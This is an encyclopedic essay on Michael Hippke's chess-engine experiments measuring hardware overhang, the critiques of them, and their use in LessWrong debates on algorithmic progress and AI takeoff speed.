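# Michael Hippke's chess test of hardware overhang and its use in debates on algorithmic progress

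## What Hippke measured in 2020

Hardware overhang exists when there is already enough computing power for a task and only better algorithms are missing. In August 2020, Michael Hippke tried to measure it using chess. Hippke, who calls himself "a gentleman scientist", does astrophysics in his free time and is affiliated with the Sonneberg observatory. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he asked how strongly a modern chess program would have played on the computers of the 1990s. If it would have played much better than the programs of the time, those computers were capable of stronger chess than anyone had programmed them to play, and the difference in strength measures the overhang.

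### Why an overhang would matter

*Compute* here means the amount of calculation a program uses, which in chess can be measured in positions searched or processor operations. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in software that lets a program reach a given result with less compute. The two are hard to separate using chess history alone, because new programs usually run on new machines. Hippke separated them by running new software on simulated old hardware.

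The word "overhang" comes from arguments about AI and has more than one sense. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, defines it as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives a definition closer to what Hippke measured, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. According to *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* used the phrase when discussing hard and soft takeoff. Takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which is fast in a hard takeoff and slow in a soft one.

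Overhang could speed up takeoff if building an AI of human ability takes an enormous amount of compute but running one finished copy takes very little. The machines that built the first copy could then run a great many more as soon as it is finished. The pseudonymous devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, estimates that they could run around a million or more copies of a system built along the lines of today's language models. Hippke had the same asymmetry in mind when he wrote that such an AI might run on many comparatively slow machines, with "a risk of exponential speed-up". Wasteful algorithms would make the jump larger still. If better software were discovered that could do the same work with a hundredth of the compute, the same chips could run a hundred times as many copies.

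Running a chess engine on a slow computer can measure only this last factor, the wastefulness of the algorithms. The experiment does not involve the ratio between the cost of building an AI and the cost of running it, although Hippke relies on that ratio in his introduction.

Hippke also tested a rival view. He read *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, as claiming that growth in computation had contributed orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and clever algorithms a factor of two or less. A chess overhang of about two would have fitted that claim, but not one of a hundred.

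### The method

Chess has a long record of programs, going back to one on the MANIAC computer in 1956, and a good measure of playing strength in the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their games. A player rated D points below the opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of the points, which is about 24% for a 200-point gap and about 9% for a 400-point gap.

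The modern program was Stockfish 8 (SF8), a classical engine from 2016 that evaluates positions with hand-written rules rather than a neural network. It searches through possible continuations, and each position it examines is called a node. Hippke simulated computers of different speeds by varying the total number of nodes SF8 could search during a game. If thinking time per game is fixed, a computer a tenth as fast searches a tenth as many nodes. He ran 10,000 matches of SF8 against slowed copies of itself, and against a series of older engines to calibrate the scale.

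Hippke compared the slowed copies of SF8 in steps, each with the next one in speed. SF8 at full speed rated almost 1,500 Elo points above SF8 at its slowest. By the Elo formula, the slowest copy would score about one point in 5,500 games against the fastest (own calculation), too few to measure the gap directly. Copies close in speed can both score against each other. For the rating at full speed, Hippke used a public list of engines tested on an Intel i7-4770K processor, which rated the newer Stockfish 11 at about 3,500. He calibrated his own slightly newer machine to that.

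He kept memory constant at 1 GB, which he conceded was "probably already stretching it" for a 486, the Intel processor family of the early 1990s. He also told a reader, incorrectly, that 1 GB was SF8's default. Next Chess Move's *Reduce minimum memory requirement by 16MB* reproduces a note from the engine's developers cutting the default from 32 MB to 16 MB, and dates the change to 5 August 2014, well before SF8. Hippke gave the default as 128 MB in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a follow-up he wrote after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked about the reverse experiment. The discrepancy matters little if he is right that memory size changes Stockfish's strength by only a few Elo points.

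Finally, Hippke linked the node counts to real computers. He collected old benchmarks of Stockfish and other engines, matched his ratings to MIPS (millions of instructions per second, a rough measure of processor speed), and then matched MIPS to calendar years using processor release dates. He put the error in the compute estimates at perhaps 20% and certainly under 50%, and the error in the dates at up to two years. In the comments, he added that MIPS served mainly as a lookup table for readers' convenience. The calibration itself used node speeds. For instance, a four-core i7 from 2009 searches 200 times as many nodes per second as a 300 MHz Pentium II.

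Hippke's figures for Stockfish 9 show that MIPS and nodes per second are only loosely related. An AMD Ryzen 1800, at 304,510 MIPS, searches 14,377,000 nodes per second, while a Pentium-150, at 282 MIPS, searches 5,626. Hippke gave the ratios as 19.9 nodes per MIPS for the Ryzen and 47.2 for the Pentium, but he had swapped them. The old chip therefore searches fewer nodes per instruction, and a conversion based on MIPS alone would overstate SF8's strength on old machines. Despite the swap, Hippke correctly concluded that the effect shrinks the overhang a little. He estimated the effect at a factor of two, or 18 months of hardware progress; his figures give a factor of about 2.4, or just under two years.

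### The results

SF8 plays at about 3,400 Elo on the hardware of the 2019 rating list. When slowed to about 68 MIPS, it plays at 2,850, the level Hippke assigned to the world champion Garry Kasparov. A 100 MHz 486, on sale from 1994, delivers 70 MIPS. Kasparov lost his match to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, in 1997. By this reckoning, an ordinary desktop machine running SF8 could have matched him three years earlier.

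Hippke published the fifteen pairs of MIPS and Elo values behind the SF8 curve below his post. The table below shows twelve of them. The third column, calculated from his full list, gives the Elo points SF8 loses when its compute is halved again.

| MIPS | SF8's Elo rating | Elo lost at the next halving |
|---|---|---|
| 139,814 | 3,407 | 32 |
| 17,476 | 3,318 | 28 |
| 4,369 | 3,260 | 35 |
| 1,092 | 3,181 | 56 |
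| 546 | 3,125 | 74 |
| 273 | 3,051 | 96 |
| 137 | 2,955 | 124 |
| 68 | 2,831 | 160 |
| 34 | 2,671 | 201 |
| 17 | 2,470 | 251 |
| 8.5 | 2,219 | 309 |
| 4.3 | 1,910 | |

Overhang is the gap in compute between two engines at equal Elo. It is calculated by dividing the MIPS of the machine on which an old engine earned its rating by the MIPS at which SF8 has the same rating. For example, if an old engine needed 1,092 MIPS to play at 2,671 and SF8 needs 34, the ratio is 32, an overhang of about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The points SF8 gains or loses in the second column don't measure overhang, because they compare one engine at different speeds.

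One reader found a gap of that size on Hippke's graph for engines from around 2000, and Hippke agreed with the reading. His headline figure is larger because it describes the gap at its widest, which he put at "slightly more than 10 years", or a factor of between a hundred and a thousand in compute. Hippke assumed that speed doubles every 18 months, so the years can be converted into factors. Ten years contain 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 is about 100, or two orders of magnitude. Three orders would take ten doublings, or fifteen years. So "slightly more than 10 years" matches the lower end of his range, and the 1.5 orders for engines from around 2000 equal seven and a half years.

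The ten years compare one home computer with another and are not counted from the Deep Blue match, which came only three years after the 486. As a rough check, the best PC program on a long-running Swedish rating list first passed 2,850 in 2006, twelve years after the 100 MHz 486, which agrees well with Hippke. The agreement is weaker in compute. The program, Rybka, earned its 2,902 points on a 1.2 GHz Athlon, a processor from about 2000 that delivers some 3,560 MIPS. SF8 needs about 100 MIPS for that rating, so the factor is 35, again about 1.5 orders of magnitude (own calculation, and the two rating lists need not agree exactly). An overhang can look bigger in years than in compute if the testers used an old machine.

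### Two slips in the post

*Measuring hardware overhang* reports that SF8 falls below 3,000 Elo when compute drops from 10^5 MIPS "to a few times 10^3". But in Hippke's own list, SF8 still plays at about 3,240 Elo with 3,000 MIPS and falls below 3,000 only near 190 MIPS. The 10^3 is probably a typo for 10^2, because he then describes the drop as two to three orders of magnitude, which fits 190 MIPS but not several thousand.

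Hippke's other slip is in describing how Elo grows with compute. He observed that the top engines of successive years lie roughly along a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, and concluded that Elo grows "with the square of compute". Such a line means that Elo grows with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points. Under a square law, doubling compute would quadruple a rating and raise a 2,000-point engine to 8,000. The logarithmic reading also matches other data. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which follows chess programs from 1957 to 2019, reports 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase and cites the Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200.

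Even a logarithm only approximates the results for SF8 alone. A gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute is about 73 per doubling, and SF8 gains at that rate in only one part of the table, around 300 to 500 MIPS. The gain per doubling is about 300 points near the bottom of the table and falls to about 30 near the top. Neither error affects the overhang estimate, which depends on the measurements, not the formula.

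### Slow machines and neural networks

The steep losses at the bottom of the table fit Hippke's observation that the gap between SF8 and the engines of the time narrows on the 386 computers of the late 1980s. He thought this was because even a good algorithm can do little on a very slow machine. If so, the software gains in chess are partly scale-dependent progress, meaning improvement whose benefit grows with the compute available, and a single figure for the overhang holds only for machines of a certain speed.

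Hippke expected the same limit to apply to future engines. By August 2020 Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at modern speeds, but he did not know how much of that gain would remain on a 100 MHz 486. He suspected diminishing returns and guessed that the total gain on such a machine would stay below three orders of magnitude.

Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, a newer kind of engine that judges positions with a neural network. With suitable hardware, engines of this type can outplay classical ones, but Leela did worse on old machines. It reached about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions, while SF8 needed about half the compute to reach the same level. Hippke found that Leela's strength fell considerably faster than SF8's as the hardware slowed, especially without a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which such networks normally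 run. He wrote that some old computers might be unable to run a large network at all, but accepted a reader's objection that a machine needs to hold only one layer of the network in memory at a time and so could still run it slowly.

The comparison matters for any inference from chess to AI in general, because most modern AI consists of neural networks. Still, a factor of two is small compared with the headline figure, and Leela on a Pentium played above Kasparov's level. Hippke himself wrote that if advanced AI depends on special chips, the large stock of older computers is useless to it, and the overhang stays small until manufacturers have produced enough of those chips.

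Hippke still thought it likely, according to his summary, that later software would get a hundred to a thousand times more out of the computers of 2020. The post supports this only by analogy with chess, where the improvement had already happened. He had no measurements from any other field, and he proposed repeating the exercise for voice and image recognition to find out whether the chess figure was typical.

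## Objections to the measurement and to chess as a test case

Most objections to Hippke's result concern whether measurements on a slowed-down modern machine hold for a real computer of the 1990s. Others concern whether a result in chess applies to anything else.

### Processors and memory

One commenter on the 2020 post compared the 486 with a recent Intel chip. Each core of the modern chip executes about 700 times as many instructions per second, but the delay in fetching data from memory has shrunk only six- or sevenfold. A modern processor therefore wastes more of its cycles waiting for data, and the commenter guessed that SF8 would do better on old machines than one would expect from their MIPS.

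Hippke answered that his benchmarks show the opposite, with the old Pentium searching fewer nodes per instruction than the modern Ryzen. Any gain the old chips got from quicker memory was therefore smaller than their losses elsewhere. A likely reason is that Stockfish stores the board as 64-bit numbers, which a modern chip handles in one step and a 32-bit Pentium in two or more.

Hippke also gave the engine more memory than a machine of the period would have had. Chess engines store positions they have already evaluated in a hash table, so they don't have to search them again when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Hippke allowed a gigabyte for this table, while a 486 commonly had tens of megabytes, but he thought the difference would take less than a year off the overhang. Christiano was less sure. In his July 2021 LessWrong post, *How much chess engine progress is about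 adapting to bigger computers?*, he asked for further tests that limited the engine to the memory of a machine of the period, and in the comments he listed memory among his concerns about Hippke's experiment.

Hippke is probably right, because a slow machine has little to store. SF8 reaches Kasparov's level with roughly 83,000 nodes per move, and each entry in its hash table takes about ten bytes, so the search for one move fits in a megabyte and a whole 40-move game in about 35 megabytes (own calculation).

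### Stored knowledge

Modern engines can also use endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. The seven-piece tables fill 140 terabytes, far more than any home computer of the 1990s could hold, and Hippke put their value at about 50 Elo points. Near Kasparov's level, that is worth about half a doubling of compute, or nine months of hardware progress at Hippke's rate (own calculation). For the tests in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he used no endgame tables and no opening books, whose influence he called small. He also switched off pondering, in which an engine keeps calculating during the opponent's turn and gains perhaps 50% more time. These aids make little difference to his result, which he states in orders of magnitude.

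Stockfish itself contains a less visible kind of stored computation, which comes from its development. In *The future of computer chess*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, one member points out that Stockfish's developers build it with what amounts to a supercomputer cluster, although most people run it on desktops, laptops and phones. The developers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games, so a copy of SF8 on a 486 would benefit from far more computing than any 486 could have supplied.

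This makes it doubtful that the programmers of 1994 could have found the program by thinking harder. It doesn't reduce the overhang as Hippke defined it, since the 486 would still have been fast enough to run the program. Christiano wanted to exclude any knowledge that took more compute to produce than people could have afforded at the time, because including it might greatly overstate what human research achieves.

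### The second measurement

Hippke repeated the experiment in July 2021 and published the steps in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. This time he counted nodes directly, which he thought better than using MIPS as a stand-in. He started from CCRL, a public rating list for engines, which rates Stockfish 8 at 3,302 points on a 2.4 GHz Athlon. The list allows 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds per move. Hippke estimated that this machine searches 777,000 nodes per second, or 17.5 million per move. He then played Stockfish 8 against a copy with half the time, and continued down through twelve halvings.

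The first halving lowered SF8's rating by 14 Elo points and the last by 335, which left it at 1,903 points with 4,300 nodes per move. The losses in between are uneven, with three successive halvings around Kasparov's level lowering the rating by 53, 175 and 86 points. Hippke played 100 games for the first step, too few to distinguish a 14-point loss from zero. At lower node counts he played 1,000 games per step, but the losses there still vary several times more than chance should produce. On the machine he describes, a move near Kasparov's level takes about a hundredth of a second, so small timing delays may have disturbed the games. The unevenness hardly affects the number of nodes needed for 2,850 Elo, which is about 83,000 per move with or without smoothing (own calculation).

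The curve barely changed from the year before. If one MIPS in the 2020 list stands for 1,000 nodes per move, the two lists share thirteen steps, and their ratings at those steps differ by at most 45 points. But Hippke moved the date at which SF8 reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. The PC programs of the day reached that level in about 2006, so he again put the largest gap at around ten years, though he remarked that his old figure had shown a gap of more like fifteen.

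The new date doesn't follow from the processor speeds in the post. Hippke lists a 386 from 1989 at 1,000 nodes per second, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 and a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 at 127,000. At 22.5 seconds per move, SF8 needs 3,700 nodes per second to play at 2,850, which falls between the speeds of the 386 and the 75 MHz Pentium. The table shows how much the date depends on thinking time, with the years interpolated between Hippke's processors (own calculation).

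| Time per move | Nodes per second needed for 2,850 Elo | When a home computer reached that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 83,000 | about 1998 |
| 22.5 seconds | 3,700 | about 1993 |
| 3 minutes | 460 | before 1989 |

Hippke's date of 1997 holds only for a thinking time of about one second per move. He anchored his scale of years at about 200,000 nodes per second in 2000 and 100 million in 2022, and a straight line between those points puts 83,000 nodes per second in 1997. He seems to have matched nodes per *move* to nodes per *second* and left out the thinking time. With the 22.5 seconds per move used for SF8's rating, the date moves back to about 1993, close to his original answer, and the gap to the PC programs of 2006 grows to about thirteen years.

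Kasparov and Deep Blue played even more slowly, with two hours each for the first 40 moves, or an average of three minutes per move. At that pace even the 386 would search 180,000 nodes per move, enough for about 3,000 Elo on Hippke's ladder. Hippke warned that the speeds he assigned to each year could be wrong by a factor of a few for machines before 2000. Thinking time makes a bigger difference than that, and leaving it out understates the overhang.

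### Engine ratings and human ratings

All these dates assume that 2,850 on an engine list means the same as Kasparov's 2,850. One reader asked whether a rating of 2,800 in the 1990s meant the same strength as 2,800 today. Hippke replied that the top hundred human players had risen from 2,600 in 1970 to 2,700, which some people attributed to stronger players. He saw no problem for computer chess.

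His reply deals with drift in human ratings. A bigger uncertainty is whether engine and human ratings share a scale. Engines on rating lists play other engines, and those games can't establish how engine ratings compare with human ones. Adding 100 points to every engine on a list would leave the differences between them, and so the predicted results, unchanged.

*The New Chess World Champion*, an essay written almost 18 years after Deep Blue's win, finds that the human and engine rating scales roughly agree. It assumes that speed doubles every two years and that each doubling adds 50 Elo points, which gives 450 points since 1997. Adding these to Kasparov's rating of 2,850 gives 3,300, about what the engine Komodo 8 then had on several lists. But this calculation attributes the whole gain to faster hardware, although the essay also credits better algorithms and reports that the estimated gain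 per doubling had by then fallen to closer to 30 points. Such rough agreement can't rule out an offset of one or two hundred points between the scales.

Such an offset would move the dates by only a few years. If Kasparov's play corresponds to 3,050 on the engine list, SF8 would need about 340,000 nodes per move, four times as many as before. A home computer would have been fast enough in about 1996 at 22.5 seconds per move, and in about 1991 at three minutes (own calculation). The comparison between engines carries a similar risk, because SF8's rating comes from CCRL and those of the old PC programs from the Swedish list.

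Self-play may distort the ladder too. A commenter on Christiano's post said that matches between versions of the same engine are known to overstate gains in strength, and Hippke built his ladder from matches of SF8 against itself. If the ladder's steps are too large, SF8 loses fewer than 452 points when reduced to 83,000 nodes and would match Kasparov's level with even less compute. Christiano suggested checking the results against a third engine.

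### What developers tune engines for

Another reader was surprised that SF8's curve was flat at the top, and wondered whether this was a fact about chess or a result of where programmers put their effort. Hippke explained that the best-known engine competitions use games of 3 to 90 minutes, so developers have reason to tune for many millions of nodes per move. They do most of their testing in much shorter games, 30 seconds in Stockfish's case, but these still allow a few million nodes per move. He thought nobody optimised for fewer nodes than that, though he suggested asking a Stockfish developer.

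SF8 reaches Kasparov's level at 83,000 nodes, far below the range for which anyone tunes an engine. A team trying to write the best engine for a 486 would presumably beat SF8 on it. Hippke also pointed out that SF8 had to be recompiled for the simpler instruction sets of old processors, and that leaving it otherwise unchanged might make it a few times slower than necessary. Both points suggest that he underestimated the overhang.

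The choice of engine also matters. Hippke found a similar experiment with Houdini 3, an engine he dates to 2013, and added it to his graph. Going from 4 million nodes per move to 4,000 lowers Houdini's rating by about 1,600 Elo points and SF8's by under 1,400. Houdini's gain per doubling falls below 70 points only beyond about 4 million nodes, compared with about 1 million for SF8. If Houdini's starting rating was near 3,200, as Hippke supposed, it needs about 370,000 nodes to reach 2,850, between four and five times as many as SF8 (own calculation). This ratio is rough because engines count nodes slightly differently, but a test with Houdini could still have produced a date several years later.

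The reader asked whether Stockfish was simply better optimised for small machines. Engine programmers had earlier leaned towards the opposite view. In *Houdini 3*, another TalkChess thread, the Komodo developer Larry Kaufman asked why Komodo and Stockfish were weak at bullet chess, in which a whole game lasts a minute or two. The forum member Thorsten Czub replied that both programs were designed to judge positions well, which helps in slow games, while their rivals relied on search. That exchange concerned a much older Stockfish than SF8, and four years of testing in short games could have changed its strengths. Nobody in either discussion had measured the cause.

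### How much overhang remains

A commenter on the 2020 post objected that the experiment can't support Hippke's forecast of large further gains from software. The commenter argued that it proves chess had an overhang when IBM built Deep Blue, but doesn't set an upper limit on that overhang, because a program far better than Stockfish might exist. It also doesn't show how much overhang remains.

The commenter gave examples of both extremes. No known theorem rules out a program efficient enough to play perfect chess on a vacuum-tube computer. The usual results on the difficulty of games don't settle this, because they describe how the work grows with the size of the board, and a chessboard has a fixed size. At the other extreme, the addition of binary numbers never had an overhang. The obvious method takes a few logic gates per digit, and every method needs at least one per digit, because changing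 any digit changes the sum. Chess in 2020 might have been close to this second extreme, with nearly all the gains already made.

Stockfish's later progress shows that it had not reached that point in 2016. Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at modern speeds, where Stockfish 8 gains around 30 points from each doubling of compute. Stockfish 8 would therefore need about five doublings, or 30 times the compute, to catch up (own calculation), and more if its gains keep shrinking. So a considerable overhang remained at high speeds. The objection still holds for the future and for slow machines.

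### One game among many problems

Even a perfect measurement would cover only chess. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess is far from typical of the problems AI researchers study. In the commenter's view, its long history implies unusually slow progress, and its record looks steady partly because of selection bias, since people looking for a long, clean series pass over fields that one discovery transformed. For most of that history, chess engines improved through faster computers and narrow tricks, such as faster board representations, better evaluation functions, and tables of openings and endings. In other fields, a single paper may cut the compute needed for a problem by twenty orders of magnitude, or programmers may have known a good method from the start and gained only from hardware. The commenter asked for a reason to expect advanced AI to fall near chess on this range,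 and said the results were "likely useless" if Christiano had picked chess only because it was easy to measure.

Christiano replied that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks", so the analogy seemed fine to him in that respect. He knew of very few enormous breakthroughs on problems people already cared about, and thought the big discoveries had come before the problems mattered. He expected AI that helps with research to resemble chess, factoring or image classification more than multiplication. On ease of measurement, he thought a uniform scale of performance mostly just makes the data cleaner. Image classification lacks such a scale because researchers keep moving on to harder tasks.

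He agreed that fields differ and concluded that one should study many of them, including those with sudden breakthroughs. He argued that someone who knows facts about several fields will usually predict a new one better than someone who dismisses each field as unrepresentative. This is a good reason to collect the chess data, but he also concedes much of the criticism by giving it. A factor of a hundred or more in one game can't serve as an estimate for AI in general until studies of other fields find similar figures.

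Neural networks complicate the comparison between old and new engines. A commenter who knew Go programs better than chess programs pointed to KataGo, an open-source Go engine built around a trained network. On a single processor core, with almost no search, it holds a strong amateur rank of 5 dan on the Online Go Server. Older Go programs can't reach that rank even on large computing clusters. The commenter credited the improvement mainly to hardware, because the search methods were old and faster machines had made it practical to train large networks. On this view, comparing old and new engines mostly measures neural network training, which 1990s machines couldn't have carried out.

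Christiano thought this would be decisive only if progress in machine learning were unrelated to progress in other software, and he had seen no evidence of that. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks. Hippke pointed to his test of Leela, which was weak on slow machines but gained strength with compute much as a classical engine does, and slightly faster at the highest compute levels.

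KataGo fits Hippke's definition of overhang better than the objection implies. If one modern core can run the finished network at 5 dan, an older cluster could probably have run it too, and only the network was missing. But training the network took more computation than those clusters could manage. Hardware from an earlier decade may have been fast enough to run engines of this kind but far too slow to train them.

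## Christiano's question and the argument over takeoff speed, 2021 to 2024

In his experiments of 2020 and July 2021, Hippke slowed a modern engine to the speed of old machines. Christiano also wanted to see an old engine run on modern machines. He was interested in what happens when AI does AI research, which would greatly increase the effort going into software. He hoped the history of chess engines would show how much difference such an increase makes.

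### Better software and better-adapted software

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which grew out of a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, Christiano divided progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation is easy to mistake for better software. Suppose a technique helps only in searches of a hundred million positions. A programmer in 1995 might have thought of it but had no use for it. When it appears in the engines of 2015, it looks like a software advance, but faster hardware made it worth writing, and hiring more programmers in 1995 would not have produced the gain sooner. Only software improvements that help at a fixed amount of compute show what more research effort would have achieved. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) tried to estimate that return on research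 effort from Stockfish's development records.

Christiano proposed two matches between a leading engine of the 1990s and a recent one. In the old-hardware match, the old engine runs on the machine it was written for, and the testers cut the new engine's compute until the two are level. The ratio measures better software alone, and may understate it if programmers have stopped optimizing for small machines. In the new-hardware match, the new engine runs on a modern machine, and the testers raise the old engine's compute until it catches up. This ratio also includes adaptation to larger hardware, because the old engine wasn't designed to use that much compute. In Christiano's example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware to draw level, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Better software would account for a factor of 100 and adaptation for another 100 (own calculation).

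Christiano suggested Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, as the old engine. He offered at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment within three months, and $10,000 for a clean one that convinced him. After a reader pointed him to Hippke's 2020 post, he said he would probably pay Hippke $1,000 for it. He would have paid about $3,000 if the work had not already existed. He still wanted old engines on new hardware, the raw data with enough detail to reproduce the numbers, and stricter controls on memory and endgame tables for the full prize. He also planned to invite public criticism before paying.

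Hippke proposed running a 1997 and a 2021 chess engine on both a 1997 and a 2021 computer. He predicted that algorithms would explain about 70% of the gain and compute 30%, having first swapped the two figures by mistake. He reasoned that Stockfish had gained 700 Elo points in about eight years at constant compute, while faster hardware had added 375 points at 70 per doubling. He put hardware growth at 400-fold, but 375 points at that rate are 5.4 doublings, or about 40-fold (own calculation). Both inputs to his prediction later turned out to be too high.

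### An old engine that lost every game

Hippke reported the reverse experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He couldn't use the Fritz of the 1990s, because versions before 2001 lack the standard interface through which test programs control an engine. He used Rebel 6 instead, which its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted to the interface. The Rebel series had won the world championship in 1992. Hippke let Rebel 6 play Stockfish overnight, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

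A player who never scores has no measurable rating, since any sufficiently large gap would explain the result. Published ratings put Rebel 6 at 2,415 points on a 90 MHz Pentium and Stockfish 13 at 3,544. Hippke expected one draw in 2,199 games with that gap, but the Elo formula gives about one in 330. A thousand straight losses imply a gap of at least 1,130 points, about the same as the published one (own calculation). Since a modern machine should have made Rebel considerably stronger, either the formula fails for gaps this large or something in the set-up weakened Rebel. Hippke was on holiday without a powerful computer and asked readers to take over. The old engine on new hardware was the one pairing he had not measured before, and its strength remained unknown.

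He did manage a smaller comparison, between Stockfish 3 of 2013 (SF3) and Stockfish 13 of 2021 (SF13). SF3 needed 32 times as much compute to match SF13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. For hardware, he compared good desktop processors from the two years, which search 10 million and 78 million nodes per second, a factor of about eight. Giving SF3 eight times the compute closed 189 Elo points of the gap. The size of the whole gap depends on which engines play. It is 631 points in the Stockfish team's tests of one version against another, but 379 on the CCRL list, where many different engines play.

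Hippke concluded that compute explains 30 to 50% of the progress in computer chess and algorithms the remainder. His percentages are 189 divided by 631 and by 379. But both of those gaps compare the two programs at equal speed, so they contain no hardware progress at all. Someone who replaced SF3 on the 2013 machine with SF13 on the 2021 machine gained the software gap *and* the hardware gain, and the total has to include both (own calculation):

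| Measure | Software gain | Hardware gain | Hardware's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, many engines | 379 | 189 | 33% |
| Elo, Stockfish against itself | 631 | 189 | 23% |
| Doublings of compute | 5 | 3 | 38% |

Adding the Elo points assumes that SF13 gains as much from a faster machine as SF3 did. It probably gains less, which would reduce hardware's share a little further. The 631-point gap is also hard to reconcile with the other results. SF3 gained 189 points from three doublings and matched SF13 after two more. Those last two would have had to add 442 points, although each doubling normally adds less than the one before. Counting doublings does not require choosing a rating scale and is the safest of the three measures.

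The split also depends on the period. An eightfold gain in eight years means speed doubled every 32 months. If it had doubled every 18 months, as Hippke assumed for earlier decades, hardware would have contributed just over five doublings, about as much as software (own calculation).

The test has two weaknesses as an answer to Christiano. First, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network since version 12, so part of SF13's advantage comes from training on modern machines. Christiano had planned to use a version from before August 2020 for this reason. Second, Hippke tried only games of 30 seconds or less, but he would have needed the ratio at two very different levels of play to separate better software from adaptation.

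### Winning the 1995 championship with less compute

The chess results became part of a larger dispute in December 2021. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had forecast human-level AI for around 2052 by estimating when researchers could afford computation on a scale suggested by the human brain and evolution. Her model assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given task every two to three years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He expected AI to come from new kinds of algorithm, not from versions of current ones that needed less compute.

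Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) reproduces much of the argument. Yudkowsky pointed out that, at Cotra's rate of progress, 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He thought this was absurd. His test is in effect Christiano's new-hardware match applied to Go.

In the comments, Shulman defended the emphasis on compute, arguing that it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He cited the chess experiments among the evidence that hardware had contributed more. His claim was strongest if hardware also gets credit for the software written to exploit it. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the classical search method of chess engines, could ever match AlphaGo with a reasonable amount of extra compute. Mark Xu replied that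 every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, with steeply diminishing returns beyond it. A new algorithm may be only moderately better within the old one's range. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with more compute after the old one stops, and Xu counted this mostly as hardware progress.

So part of the disagreement was about how to classify the gains from adapting software to new hardware. Shulman and Xu credited them to hardware, while Yudkowsky, in his Go example, credited them to software. Charlie Steiner raised a more substantial objection. He agreed that programmers adapt software to the available machines, but argued that better software might still change the hardware requirement for general AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves.

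Christiano answered Steiner with graphs Hippke had made, which neither Christiano nor Hippke had yet written up. The graphs compared Fritz, the 1995 champion, with SF8, chosen because it has no neural network, so the comparison leaves out most of the compute spent during development. A team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner, and a team with modern hardware could have won with far less than a thousandth of the winner's spending on compute. Christiano wrote that, by this measure, software had been several times less important than hardware, although investment in software had grown much faster. "Several times" may be a little strong, because a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, while twenty years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling is about 13, a bit more than twice as many (own calculation).

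Christiano then asked how much hardware and software progress each help a team reach the playing strength of 2015 chess engines. By that measure, software looks far more important, because no realistic amount of compute would bring the old algorithms up to that level.

The answers differ because each additional Elo point takes more compute at higher levels of play. On SF8's curve, a 150-point software improvement is equivalent to about one doubling of compute at 34 MIPS and five at modern speeds.

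One reply to Christiano put this into a formula, ignoring all constants. If Elo equals log(log(compute)) plus time, and compute grows as e^t, then log(compute) is t and Elo is log(t) + t. Its rate of growth is 1/t + 1, where 1/t comes from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware would therefore have driven most of the progress in chess before t = 1, and software most of it afterwards.

In this model, a software improvement equivalent to raising compute from 100 units to 10,000 is also equivalent to raising it from 10,000 to 100 million, because each step squares the compute. The same improvement is worth a factor of 100 on the small machine and 10,000 on the large one (own calculation). But the model assumes that software adds the same number of Elo points on every machine, whereas Hippke found that the gap between SF8 and older engines narrows on very slow computers. The formula therefore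 omits adaptation, the effect Christiano wanted to isolate. The commenter also doubted that other problems would follow the same curve.

### What the factor of 50 means for takeoff

On takeoff speed, Christiano pointed to a hypothetical project that travels back in time with twenty years of progress in chess software and could match the leading project of 1995 with a fiftieth of the compute. He did not state the implication, but it seems to be that even an enormous lead in algorithms is worth a limited amount of money, because a rival could keep up by spending fifty times as much. If AI researchers did twenty years of software work in one year, the chess figure would suggest a large but limited saving in compute that year, about fiftyfold.

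This reasoning holds only at the 1995 level of play. A project that used its better software to play more strongly, rather than to cut costs, could reach a level its rivals couldn't match however much they spent. Christiano also noted that the ratio would be much more extreme for Deep Blue. The factor of 50 doesn't refute Steiner's argument either, because it measures what chess programmers found in twenty years, not how much remains to be found in another field. That dispute had already come up under Christiano's original question.

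LessWrong's readers revisited both of Hippke's main posts in the forum's annual reviews, which look back at posts from an earlier year. A reviewer of *Measuring hardware overhang* observed that the idea of algorithmic progress implies an overhang, in this case one worth more than ten years of hardware growth. An overhang by Hippke's definition therefore exists in every field where algorithms improve, but a fast takeoff would also require the improvement to be sudden.

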